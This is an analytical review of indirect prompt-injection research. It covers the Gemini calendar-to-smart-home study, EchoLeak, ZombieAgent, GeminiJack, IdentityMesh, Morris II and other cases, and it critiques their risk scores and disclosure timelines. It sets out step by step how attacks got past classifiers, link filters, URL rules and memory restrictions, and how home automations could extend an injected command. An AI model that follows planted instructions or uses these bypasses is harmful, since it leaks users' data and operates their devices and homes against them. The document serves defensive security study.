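Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each scenario's impact and likelihood, then used a grid to combine the two ratings into a risk level.

An attack's impact is the worst of its four ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm, each on a scale of negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. Opening the window causes negligible financial harm, and the operational harm is minor because the user can close it again. The safety harm is severe because a burglar could climb in. The privacy harm is critical because someone could photograph the user at home, so the overall impact is critical. The boiler's worst rating is moderate, for safety.

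Likelihood is the plain average of six factors, each scored from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy):

| Factor | Gemini as tested | Score | With the proposed defences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 | A cluster of graphics processors | 1 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate | 2 | A specialist with a doctorate in AI | 1 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 | How Google built the defences | 0 |
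| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 | Several months | 0 |
| User's part | A frequent action | 2 | A frequent action | 2 |

For Gemini as tested, the average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5. Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". With the defences it is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17, and the band from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". (Phishing starts slightly lower, at 2.17 or "likely", because the victim also has to type in personal details.)

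In the grid, a critical impact is a critical risk if it is very likely and a medium risk if it is unlikely. The risk from the window attack therefore falls from critical to medium, and the risk from the boiler attack, which has a moderate impact, falls from high to low. None of the 14 scenarios stays above medium risk.

These numbers are expert judgements rather than measurements. "Very likely" means that an attack takes few resources and is simple to attempt. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows planted text, or what share of people have calendars that accept a stranger's invitation. The worm and the window attack both score 2.5, although the researchers opened a window and never built a worm.

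Experts can disagree about how likely the same attack is. Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, and according to Embrace The Red, Google assessed its likelihood and impact as low. Nassi and colleagues rate the disinformation scenario, which rests on that attack, as very likely. They agree with Google that the overall risk is low, but only because they think the harm is slight. Google didn't publish its reasoning, so the two sides may have meant different things by "likelihood".

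The scores with defences deserve less confidence than the original ones, since nobody tested them. The researchers proposed five measures:

- keeping each agent's context private;
- stopping agents from starting one another, and asking the user before one agent uses a second tool;
- screening what goes into and comes out of agents with fixed rules;
- asking the user to confirm operations that involve outside data;
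- comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside content, and asking the user if the two differ.

Gemini already had the first measure and half of the second at the start of the window, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the rest. Yet the researchers give every class of threat the same six scores, even though they assign all five measures to the smart-home attacks and only one to tool misuse. It seems unlikely that one measure would hinder an attacker exactly as much as five.

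The average score of 7/6 is also just below the threshold for "moderately likely". One more point on any factor, for example because an attacker could prepare in less than a month, would raise it to 8/6, or about 1.33, which is above the threshold. All six of the medium risks in the grid, including the window and the video call, would then become high. The estimate may have been optimistic. SafeBreach later got past the defences that Google actually deployed, which differed from the proposed set, by using text in ordinary phone notifications and finding the weak point through trial and error.

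The impact ratings matter less to the outcome. If someone removes the photography worry as far-fetched, the window's worst impact rating is severe and its risk starts at very high, but the risk still ends at medium.

### The 73% figure

Nassi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk to users, but the share in their own list is 10 out of 14, or 71%. The list has four critical risks, two very high, four high, three medium and one low.

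The difference probably comes from an earlier count. Nassi and colleagues mention 15 exploitations and the same 73% in the abstract for their conference talk, and 11 out of 15 is 73%. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, a report from the Black Hat security conference, also gives the number as 15. The fifteenth may have been the second version of the Zoom attack, which began with an email, but the researchers do not say.

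The rating for disinformation contains a smaller error. The paper's text describes the harm as minor, which combined with a likelihood of "very likely" should give a medium risk, but the list rates the risk as low. Correcting this would leave the share at 10 out of 14.

Leaving out the three scenarios without a new test gives 8 out of 11, which is also 73%, so the untested scenarios do not inflate the figure. A bigger problem is that the percentage depends on how the researchers divided up their list. They count the boiler and the lights separately, though both attacks have the same route and the same rating. Counting them as one would lower the share to 9 out of 13, or 69%. The figure covers only scenarios that the researchers picked, so it does not measure what proportion of attacks on real users would do serious harm.

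### Disclosure and Google's reply

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 through its reward programme for finding security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes, and the two sides met by video on 6 March. On 13 June, Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which thanks the three researchers by name and describes some defences as still rolling out. On 26 June, Google asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper. They gave their talk at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, on 10 August.

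In its statement, Google thanks the researchers and says their work led to a "focused, high-priority effort" to speed up its defences. It lists wider use of confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected instructions, and says all users had these before the findings became public. In the longer version, Google also says it reran the original prompts and many variations of them to check the fixes. It gives no results from those tests, so readers of the statement cannot tell how many variations still got through.

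The statement also calls the techniques "theoretical". That word fits the worm, but not the attacks that the researchers had filmed working on Google's live products.

Embrace The Red reports that Rehberger described the underlying method, delayed triggering, to Google more than 12 months before the memory report of December 2024. The method still worked in the tests that Nassi and colleagues reported in February 2025. It is unclear how many of Google's other protections were active then, because the researchers say only that the ones Google describes in its June post "were ineffective or weren't deployed". The tests are evidence against a detector only if it was running and missed the planted titles.

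### What carries over to the models of 2026

The study tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which Gemini 2.5 was already replacing when Google published its June post. In that post, Google says that training Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks significantly improved its resistance to indirect prompt injection. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes an ongoing cycle in which Google collects new attacks, generates variations on them and retrains both its detectors and Gemini. SafeBreach later found that Gemini refused every plain attempt at delayed triggering, which is independent evidence that the 2025 prompts stopped working.

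Readers therefore can't tell from the study how often a current assistant would follow a planted title. They also can't tell how often the 2025 models did, so there is no baseline for measuring any improvement. Gavish reports that the success rate of attacks has fallen but gives neither the earlier rate nor the current one.

The finding about the design has remained more relevant than the individual attacks. Any assistant in which the same model reads strangers' text and can start tools has the weakness that the boiler test exposed, even if the model is rarely fooled. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), a short Schneier on Security post praising the study, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and argues that no one can block prompt injections as a class without new fundamental science. The Gemini tests are consistent with that view but can't establish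 it, because they covered only one company's assistants over a few months and didn't include an orchestrator built differently.

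## Has the same thing happened in other assistants, and outside the laboratory?

Researchers have used planted text to cross from one app to another in assistants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic, and in other Google products. These were demonstrations, and the companies then fixed most of the flaws. There is much less evidence of criminals doing the same to real users.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a company's files

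In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, mostly from Aim's account. Copilot had several safeguards, and the researchers needed a way past each of them:

1. A classifier checked incoming content for instructions aimed at Copilot. The researchers worded their email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through.
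2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot looked for relevant material, found the email as well as internal files, and put both in its context.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive details from the context into a web address in its answer. A filter removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. At this point the data would leave only if the employee clicked the link. The researchers therefore had Copilot present the address as an image, because the employee's software loads images automatically.
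5. The software refused images from unapproved sites. However, one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches pages from elsewhere, so the request went to that service, which passed it on to the researchers' server.

Copilot treated a stranger's email as a request from the employee, and the employee's software accepted a Microsoft address without checking where it led. Lists of approved sites have failed in other ways too. Brodt and colleagues describe ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's assistant. An address on the approved list had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5.

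EchoLeak could take only what was already in Copilot's context. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, that included the whole chat history and the files Copilot had fetched. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, and the attack did not change or delete anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. It told Fortune (2025) that no customers were affected. Aim Security agrees, but adds that most organisations using Copilot were probably at risk until the fix because of the default settings. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft issued "emergency patches", although their own timeline shows about four months between the report and the full fix.

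They also call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a live AI product. But the survey by Brodt and colleagues lists several earlier demonstrations, including one from August 2024 that extracted login codes from Copilot itself.

### From a calendar event to code on a computer

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test on Anthropic's Claude that had a more serious effect. LayerX and Anthropic disagree about whether it exposed a flaw. Claude's desktop app accepts extensions, which connect it to online services or let it operate the computer. Unlike browser extensions, they don't run in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area with little access to the rest of the machine, so they can read files, use stored passwords and run commands.

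LayerX, a browser security company, created a Google Calendar event containing plain instructions to download and run some code. The user then asked Claude, in general terms, to check the latest events and deal with them. Claude read the event through its calendar connection and passed the instructions to Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands, which ran the code on the user's computer. LayerX reports that Claude did not ask for confirmation, and rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities.

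Anthropic declined to fix the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* (February 2026) quotes the company as saying that the flaw falls outside its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against. It says users must have installed these tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts, and it advises the same caution as with any third-party software.

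Both accounts can be accurate. Strangers can often write to a calendar, and LayerX is right that nothing stopped calendar text from reaching a tool that can do anything on the computer. Anthropic is right that this required particular choices by the user. LayerX's figure of more than 10,000 affected people is the number of active users of the extensions, not the number who had connected both a calendar and a command-running tool and turned off the prompts.

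This case is also less clear-cut than the window that opened in the Gemini study, because the user's request was vague. If someone asks an assistant to deal with their calendar events, it is unclear which actions belong to the minimal set in Ji and colleagues' definition. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have taken the request to be about scheduling conflicts. That seems right for most people, but someone who keeps a list of computer chores in their calendar might want exactly what Claude did. The test therefore combines an injection with a misreading of the request.

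A similar attack worked on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Cybersecurity Help's *New agentic browser attack lets emails trigger Google Drive wipe* reports that researchers at Straiker used an ordinary-looking email to make Comet delete the contents of a user's Google Drive. The user had asked Comet to check their email and complete their recent organisation tasks. A request like this tells the agent to take its tasks from the inbox, so an attacker only has to send the user an email containing a task.

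### ZombieAgent: getting round two rules in ChatGPT

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, from January 2026, describes attacks on ChatGPT when it is connected to services such as Gmail. In the simplest one, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for ChatGPT. When the user later asks for something that involves Gmail, ChatGPT reads the inbox, follows those instructions and sends private data to the attacker. The data leaves before the user sees an answer, and because it leaves from OpenAI's servers, security software on the user's computer can't block it.

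In earlier attacks, ChatGPT leaked stolen data by adding it to the end of a web address and opening that address, so OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing addresses. Radware got around this restriction by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT then opened the addresses, unchanged, in the order that spelled out the data.

The second rule stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in any chat that had already used a connected app. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open a connected app. The researchers uploaded a file that saved two lasting instructions in memory. One made ChatGPT look for a certain email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message, and the other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Google's early defence against delayed triggering also blocked one order of events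 but left another open.

Radware also used the inbox to spread the attack. ChatGPT sent the attacker's server a list of email addresses from the inbox, and the server mailed the same planted text to each address. Brodt and colleagues record this as self-replication, like that of the Morris II worm. However, the attacker's server made the copies, so blocking that server would have stopped the spread.

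Radware told OpenAI that an improved version of the attack had a 100% success rate, but its report does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report.

### Four more cases

GeminiJack was an attack on Gemini Enterprise, which Google sells to large organisations. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports Noma Security's findings. An attacker could plant instructions about budgets, for example, in a shared document. When any employee searched for budgets, Gemini retrieved the document along with genuine ones, gave the employee a normal answer and secretly sent company data to the attacker.

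GeminiJack could probably reach more data than EchoLeak. An attacker could use the planted text to tell Gemini to collect every document containing a word such as "salary", whereas EchoLeak took what Copilot already had in its context. Google confirmed Noma's description and said it had dealt with the problem. SecurityWeek dates Noma's report to May 2025, while SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* dates it to June and says Google had fixed the problem by November.

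*IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) describes an attack that began on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker posted a bug report containing what looked like troubleshooting steps. When a user's Comet browser processed the page, its agent opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, copied the latest email and posted it as a public comment on the bug report. On both sites, the agent's actions appeared to come from a signed-in user who was allowed to take them.

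Browsers normally stop one website from reading another, but this doesn't help when the browser's own agent carries the text from one to the other. Lanyado and colleagues also describe an attack that starts from a company's "Contact Us" form, but only as a scenario with an invented employee. They do not report any success rates or Perplexity's response.

The Morris II worm is the oldest of these cases and the furthest from a real product. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested it on an email assistant they built themselves, to avoid releasing a worm. They argue that the email features of Copilot and Gemini have the properties the worm needs, but they did not test either product. The infection rate they measured may not hold for a product with filters like Copilot's.

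The last case stayed within one app. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported on a flaw that the company Miggo Security had found in how Gemini handled Google Calendar. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. With the calendar settings many companies used, the attacker could see the new event.

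The leak didn't need a second app, because the calendar both stores private information and can show information to other people. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says Google confirmed and fixed the flaw. Miggo made the flaw public about seven months after Google described its layered defences against planted invitations. The instructions were hard to detect from their wording because they looked like something a user might well ask for.

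| Case | Where the text entered | Where the effect appeared | What the user had to do | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Email | Emails to other people, and their assistants | Have the assistant write or answer an email | The researchers told Google, OpenAI and LangChain; they tested no product |
| EchoLeak | Email | An outside server received company data | Ask Copilot a question | Microsoft fixed it |
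| IdentityMesh | Bug report on GitHub | Text from Gmail appeared in a public comment | Have the browser's agent process the page | Not reported |
| GeminiJack | Document, email or invitation | The attacker received mail, calendar entries or files | Search on a related topic | Google confirmed it and dealt with it |
| ZombieAgent | Email or uploaded file | An outside server received private data; false memories stayed in ChatGPT | Ask for something involving Gmail, or upload the file | OpenAI fixed it |
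| Claude desktop extensions | Calendar event | Code ran on the computer | Allow tools to run without prompts, then make a vague request | Anthropic declined to fix it |
| Miggo's finding | Invitation | A new event in the same calendar | Ask about the schedule | Google confirmed and fixed it |

The people who discovered five of these attacks call them "zero-click", although each required the user to do something with the assistant first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that for Morris II, the term means only that the recipient does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. The label is more misleading for the Claude test, which needed both a loosely worded request and a change to the permissions.

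Microsoft took about four months to fix its flaw, OpenAI almost three, and Google roughly five or six for GeminiJack. Anyone else who had found one of these flaws could have used it during those months. All three companies could make the repair centrally, without customers having to install an update.

Cases have continued to appear in newer products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes PleaseFix, a group of flaws affecting five AI browsers that researchers disclosed at the Black Hat USA conference in 2026. In a test on Claude in Chrome, which lets Anthropic's assistant operate the user's browser, a single request to summarise an inbox led to Gmail data being stolen and the user's Google Drive being shared.

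### A survey of 36 incidents and studies

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 prominent incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of their seven stages of attack, such as lateral movement, each included.

| Period | Entries | With lateral movement | With four or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 11 | 22 |

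The paper's abstract gives the last total as "at least twenty-one", probably because of a discrepancy in the 2024 count. Brodt and colleagues count two five-stage attacks that year in one passage, but three in their tables. The individual entries add up to 22, so the tables seem to be right.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown more complex. Their survey shows that multi-stage attacks are possible against many kinds of product, but it is weak evidence of a trend in lateral movement. The share of attacks with lateral movement rose from 25% in 2024 to 38% in 2025–2026. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, since the 12 entries for 2024 include three such attacks, and four would be expected if the true share had been the same in both periods. The survey has only three entries for 2023, too few to set a starting point.

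Publication bias is a larger problem. Researchers who try to make an assistant leak an email usually publish the result only if they succeed. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish. Radware, for example, invites readers of its report to try its protection for AI agents. A count of published attacks therefore can't show how often attacks succeed.

The entries also come from a small group of people. The survey's references credit 12 of the 36 to Johann Rehberger, who found the memory attack on Gemini. Of the 11 entries with lateral movement, three are Rehberger's, and Ben Nassi, a co-author of the survey, co-wrote three more. Without those six, the survey would have only five cases of lateral movement. Some of the growth probably also reflects what companies connected to their models, since a chatbot in 2023 usually had few other apps to reach.

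The counts also depend on how lateral movement is defined. Brodt and colleagues record none for EchoLeak or GeminiJack, though in both attacks text in an email could expose material from other apps. They may have left these out because the assistant only read from those apps and did not start another agent or program. Someone worried about private files would probably count both attacks, which would raise the figure for 2025–2026 to 10 of 21. Some earlier entries might need recounting on the same basis.

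Of the eight recent cases with lateral movement, several involve tools for programmers, and only three (the Gemini study, IdentityMesh and ZombieAgent) began or ended in an ordinary user's email or calendar.

### Attacks on real users

In 2025, Google described real-world prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare". Reports from 2026 describe criminals' tools for prompt injection, and phishing emails containing text addressed to any AI assistant that might process them. These reports suggest that researchers are no longer the only people attempting such attacks. They don't contradict Google's remark, which was about an earlier period, and they don't establish that the attempts worked. To confirm harm, an investigator would have to show that an assistant read and followed the planted text, and that someone lost something as a result.

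Descriptions of the research cases can blur this difference. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their paper's subtitle, meaning that it worked on a product in use. They also report that Microsoft found no evidence of anyone using it against customers.

*ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, has a summary labelled "AI generated" which states that data theft had already occurred before OpenAI fixed the flaw. Radware, which discovered the flaw, describes only its own demonstrations and mentions no victims. A count of real attacks based on such a database could therefore include a theft that may never have happened.

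The survey by Brodt and colleagues includes real losses of money, but none is a clear case of an injection crossing between apps. The first, by their account, was the Freysa contest of November 2024, in which a player persuaded an AI agent to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public game that invited players to try this, and the winner typed the messages directly to the agent rather than planting them where an unsuspecting user's assistant would read them.

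The survey also cites the trading agent aixbt, which lost about $100,000 in March 2025, as an example of theft by prompt injection. The headlines of the two news reports in its references disagree about the cause. According to one, somebody scammed the agent into sending the money, and according to the other, a hacker gained access to the agent's dashboard. If the second is right, this was an ordinary break-in. A third entry concerns hidden text on web pages that changed the answers of ChatGPT's search tool. The survey's table lists the result as manipulated output, and only a note in the references mentions a theft of cryptocurrency.

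The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that successful attacks are uncommon, but victims can't easily notice them, which weakens that evidence. In EchoLeak, the planted email told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. In ZombieAgent, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own network would have seen nothing unusual. The companies that run the assistants hold most of the records an investigator would need, so Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is the best available evidence on that flaw, but outsiders can't easily check it.

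There may also be simpler reasons why few cases have come to light. Ordinary phishing still works, regardless of which assistant the victim uses or what they have connected to it. An injection depends on both, and it may stop working when the company changes its model or filters. These obstacles get smaller as more people connect the same few assistants to their email.

No public report confirms that a criminal has used an injection to control a device in someone's home. Among the 36 entries in the survey, only the Gemini study involved operating household devices, which belonged to the researchers. A resident would be more likely to notice a window opening by itself than a leaked email, but few people would think to check their calendar for the cause.

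## What changes when the assistant can operate a phone and a home?

A leaked email mostly harms the people who wrote or received it, but a heater that comes on unasked can harm anyone in the building, including a visiting child or an upstairs neighbour who has never used the assistant. Visitors and neighbours can't protect themselves by changing the settings, because the settings belong to somebody else's account.

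Physical effects are also harder to undo. If an injection makes an assistant delete files or calendar events, the company can often restore them from a copy. Nobody can restore a kitchen after a fire, and closing a window doesn't bring back what a burglar took through it. (Leaked data is permanent too, but its owner can at least change any passwords in it.)

The danger of a command also depends on circumstances that the assistant may have no information about. Turning on a heater is routine when someone is sitting beside it, but in an empty house, with washing hung over it, it can start a fire. Opening a window to air a room is also routine at noon, but at night it may let in a burglar. The tool call is the same each time, so a rule based only on the call has to allow the dangerous case or block the harmless one. Smart plugs make this harder, because the platform may record only that a plug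 is on, and not whether it powers a lamp or a heater. The "moderate" safety rating that Nassi and colleagues gave the boiler test doesn't carry over to heaters in general, because a boiler normally has a thermostat and safety cut-outs, and an old fan heater on a smart plug may have neither.

Google's rules for device makers account only roughly for the circumstances of a command. *Secondary User Verification* describes three levels of check: none, a yes-or-no question, and a PIN. Air conditioners in Japan must use the yes-or-no question for temperature changes. That rule depends on the device type and the country, which software can look up. It does not take into account whether a baby is asleep in the room.

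Google describes Gemini's home controls as "for convenience only" and advises users against relying on them where a failure to start or stop could injure someone. That warning is about commands that don't work, whereas an injected command works when nobody wanted it. A failure can make an injected command worse if the user tries to reverse it through Gemini. Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, reports that Gemini on smartwatches had claimed to control lights and air conditioners when nothing had happened. Google said it had fixed this, but if someone finds a heater on and asks Gemini to turn it off, it is still safer to check the heater.

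### One permission for the whole home

A home platform such as Google Home collects devices from many manufacturers into one account. When a user connects it to the Gemini app, Gemini gets permission to control every home and device that the account can control. This includes any that the user later adds or that someone else later shares with them.

Suppose someone connects Gemini to their smart home in January to control two lamps. In June they buy motorised blinds and a heater, and a parent shares access to another house so that they can adjust its thermostat. The permission from January covers all of these. An injected prompt could now reach devices in two houses, and the parent may not know that an assistant can operate theirs. Gemini can't add devices itself, so an injected prompt can't use it to extend the permission to new ones, but the user extends the permission with each device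 they add.

Google (2026) says in its March release notes for Google Home that a command to turn off all the lights now affects only the current home. This change in how Gemini interprets a vague command should prevent accidents, but it doesn't remove Gemini's access to the other home.

According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, once one person switches a home's speakers and displays to the new assistant, it is immediately available to everyone in the home, compatible devices added later use it too, and the home can't switch back to the older Google Assistant. When Google announced Gemini for Home, its platform already had more than 800 million connected devices, and all of them gained the basic conversational controls without extra work from their makers. Many of those makers presumably designed their products for an owner pressing a button, without planning for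 a language model that also reads the owner's email.

### Locks, gates and garage doors

When Google gave the Gemini app control of home devices in November 2024, it initially excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, according to the notice quoted in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024). Willison took the exclusions as a sign that Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit", and expected security researchers to have fun with the feature. The exclusions didn't mention windows, and less than four months later Nassi and colleagues told Google that they had opened one.

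Google has since moved from a list of devices towards a rule about PINs. In the version that T3 reported, Gemini couldn't operate security devices that require a PIN, stream video from cameras or run routines (sets of actions the user has prepared in advance). By April 2026, Google let Android users start routines but still ruled out security actions that need a PIN. It gave unlocking a door as an example of something Gemini can't do.

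A PIN rule is simple to enforce, but it covers only devices that require a PIN. If an owner has wired a gate motor to an ordinary smart switch, the platform may treat the gate like a lamp and not require a PIN to open it.

The stricter rule also inconveniences users. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell complained of no longer being able to open a garage door by voice while cycling home. A Google community specialist replied that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security. The specialist suggested switching back to Google Assistant, which still allowed such actions, and ElPell did.

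PINs for voice commands are older than language-model assistants, and they guard against a different attacker: someone whose voice can reach a smart speaker. The lock maker Tedee gives the example of a stranger who rings a landline and, when the answering machine plays the call aloud, tells a nearby speaker to unlock the door. Owners don't need the PIN to unlock the door in Tedee's own app.

A PIN can also block commands in planted text, since the stranger who wrote the text doesn't know the PIN. This works only while the PIN stays out of the assistant's context. If the user has just told the assistant the PIN, or keeps it in a note the assistant can read, an injected prompt could in principle get the orchestrator to use it. Gemini avoids this problem by refusing to handle PINs at all.

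Door codes can also leak through messages. The Google Home app has buttons to copy or share a new passcode, and people send these codes to guests and cleaners. An assistant that can read those messages can read the code, so an injection that only leaks text could still let someone unlock the door at the keypad.

Voice recognition gives much weaker protection against injections. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* allows a car to be unlocked with either a PIN or a sufficiently confident match with the user's voice. A voice match can stop a stranger from giving the assistant commands, but in the window and boiler tests the real user gave the reply that triggered the action, so a voice check would have passed.

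Gemini for Home has somewhat different rules from the phone app. *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (Alexander, 2025) includes locking all the doors and showing a backyard camera. The person who manages the household can limit searches of recorded video to people whose voices the assistant recognises, or open them to guests and children. The best evidence on unlocking comes from the lock maker Nuki, which says Google Home stopped locking and unlocking Nuki locks by voice after the switch to Gemini because those actions need a PIN. This fits the rule in the phone app, but Nuki's account covers only its own locks.

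When Amazon introduced voice unlocking for Alexa, the feature was off by default, according to Consumer Reports. To turn it on, owners had to re-enter their Amazon password and set a PIN, which they then had to speak each time they unlocked the door. Garage doors seem to work similarly. In PAUL_ZAMPERIN's forum thread *Alexa voice command to open garage not working GDO blaQ*, Alexa would close the door but not open it, and the advice was to enable opening by voice and set a four-digit code. These accounts describe the older Alexa, and it is unclear whether Alexa+ applies the same rules.

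| Action | Gemini app | Gemini for Home | Alexa before Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | Not if it needs a PIN | Yes, but not Nuki's locks | Yes |
| Unlock a door | No | Not Nuki's locks; otherwise unclear | With a spoken PIN, once enabled |
| Open a garage door | No | Unclear | With a four-digit code, once enabled |
| Show a camera | Excluded at first; now unclear | Yes | Not covered here |
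| Start a routine | Yes, on Android | Yes | Yes |

Both companies are more willing to let an assistant lock a door than unlock it. Similarly, Google's automations gained the ability to arm a security system in January 2026, but not to disarm it. This is a sensible default against burglars, but locking a door can endanger someone who has stepped outside in winter without a phone or a coat.

A phone can now open a front door without the assistant. In November 2026, Google announced digital home keys in Google Wallet, which work with a tap or, on some phones, as the owner approaches. ID.nl's *Google brengt Gemini naar CarPlay en huissleutels naar Wallet* reports that, by default, the key works on a locked phone if someone has unlocked it in the past few hours, and that a stricter setting requires a PIN or fingerprint each time. The choice of setting matters if a thief has the phone, but the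 key is of little use to an attacker who can only send an invitation, because the phone has to be at the door.

### When one device sets off another

An assistant can sometimes indirectly cause an action that it isn't allowed to perform itself. The idea comes from security researchers who noticed in the late 2010s that two harmless smart-home apps could be dangerous together. For example, one app turns on a heater, and another opens the windows when the room gets warm. The first app can therefore cause the windows to open without sending the second any message, so checking each app's permissions separately will miss the problem.

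Home platforms also let users connect devices deliberately. As Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* explains, an automation has a starter, such as a plug turning on, optional conditions, such as the time of day, and one or more actions. Turning off a camera is one of the available actions. Suppose a family has a rule that turns off the indoor camera whenever the living-room lamp comes on, because they don't want it to film them in the evening. An attack could then go as follows:

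1. Planted text gets the assistant to turn on the lamp's plug, which it has permission to do.
2. The change in the plug meets the automation's starter.
3. Google Home turns off the camera.

A rule that bars the assistant from controlling cameras doesn't help, because the assistant sent no command to the camera. Under Ji and colleagues' definition of privilege escalation, only the plug command would count as an excess action, since the automation is not an agent and the second step involves no tool call.

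The attacker has to know or guess that the family has such a rule. A stranger usually can't, but a former partner or lodger might have set it up. None of the tests by Nassi and colleagues used a chain like this, so the risk is inferred from how automations work.

The available actions limit how far a chain can go. Google's list includes opening blinds and automatic chicken coop gates, and locking doors whose locks don't need a PIN, but not unlocking them. Alexa's routines can also include unlocking, according to the lock maker Schlage (2023). In a user forum thread, *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, one owner recalls that opening a garage door through a routine avoided the PIN that a direct request needed. Another suggests having Alexa turn on a virtual switch, which would prompt separate software to open the door. These are recollections and suggestions about the older Alexa,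 not tests, but the virtual switch would get around almost any rule based on device type, because Alexa would only be turning on a switch.

Google has partly closed this gap. Gemini skips any unsupported action in a routine it starts. But when a smart plug triggers an automation, the automation starts without Gemini, so Gemini has no obvious opportunity to skip unsupported actions.

Gemini for Home can also create automations from a spoken description if the household pays for a subscription. If an injected prompt created one, the automation would remain after the conversation ended, as a false memory does, but it would also operate devices. Google limits the feature to the home's administrators, but an injection acting through an administrator's account would meet that condition. Household members with the right access could see in the automation history that a rule had run, but to find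 out why it existed, they would have to trace it back to the planted text.

### What a camera sees

On 27 May 2026, Google announced an automation starter based on what a camera sees. The user describes an event in ordinary words and chooses which cameras should look for it. Google's examples include a delivery, a car door left open and a raccoon near the bins. Android Authority concludes that any visual condition Gemini can recognise will apparently work. According to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*, the feature was open to existing users in 19 countries, but not to those with business or supervised child accounts.

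A stranger can change what appears in front of a camera, and the simplest way to misuse this needs no prompt injection. If a family's blinds open when a parcel arrives, anyone can open them by carrying a box to the door. The model correctly recognises a person with a box, so the mistake is in the rule that lets a delivery control the blinds.

A stranger could also hold written instructions up to a camera and make Gemini report a scene that isn't there, though it is unclear whether this would work on Google's cameras. The damage would depend on what Gemini's output controls. If Gemini only checks whether footage matches the description a user wrote to trigger an automation, a successful attack can start that automation and nothing else. Gemini's written descriptions of footage may be riskier, because they enter the assistant's context when someone asks what happened at home that day. If a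 description repeated the stranger's words, those words would reach an assistant that has other tools available.

### Notifications, links and locked phones

Phone notifications bring together text from many apps, as a home platform brings together devices. An assistant that reads notifications aloud takes in chat messages, texts and delivery updates through a single tool, even if the user never connected those apps to it. SafeBreach used ordinary notifications in its follow-up attack on Gemini partly because anyone who can message the user can put text in one.

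An assistant can open a link to start an app it isn't connected to, as in the Zoom test. The phone can check the address before opening the link, but after that the other app controls what happens.

The lock screen offers little extra protection. It keeps out a person who picks up the phone, but planted text arrives through the owner's own accounts, so protection depends on which actions remain available while the phone is locked. Gemini can perform some actions on a locked phone if the user allows it, and Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App* reports that these include controlling "non-sensitive" devices such as lights. Limiting these actions to lights is useful, although a light can still trigger an automation.

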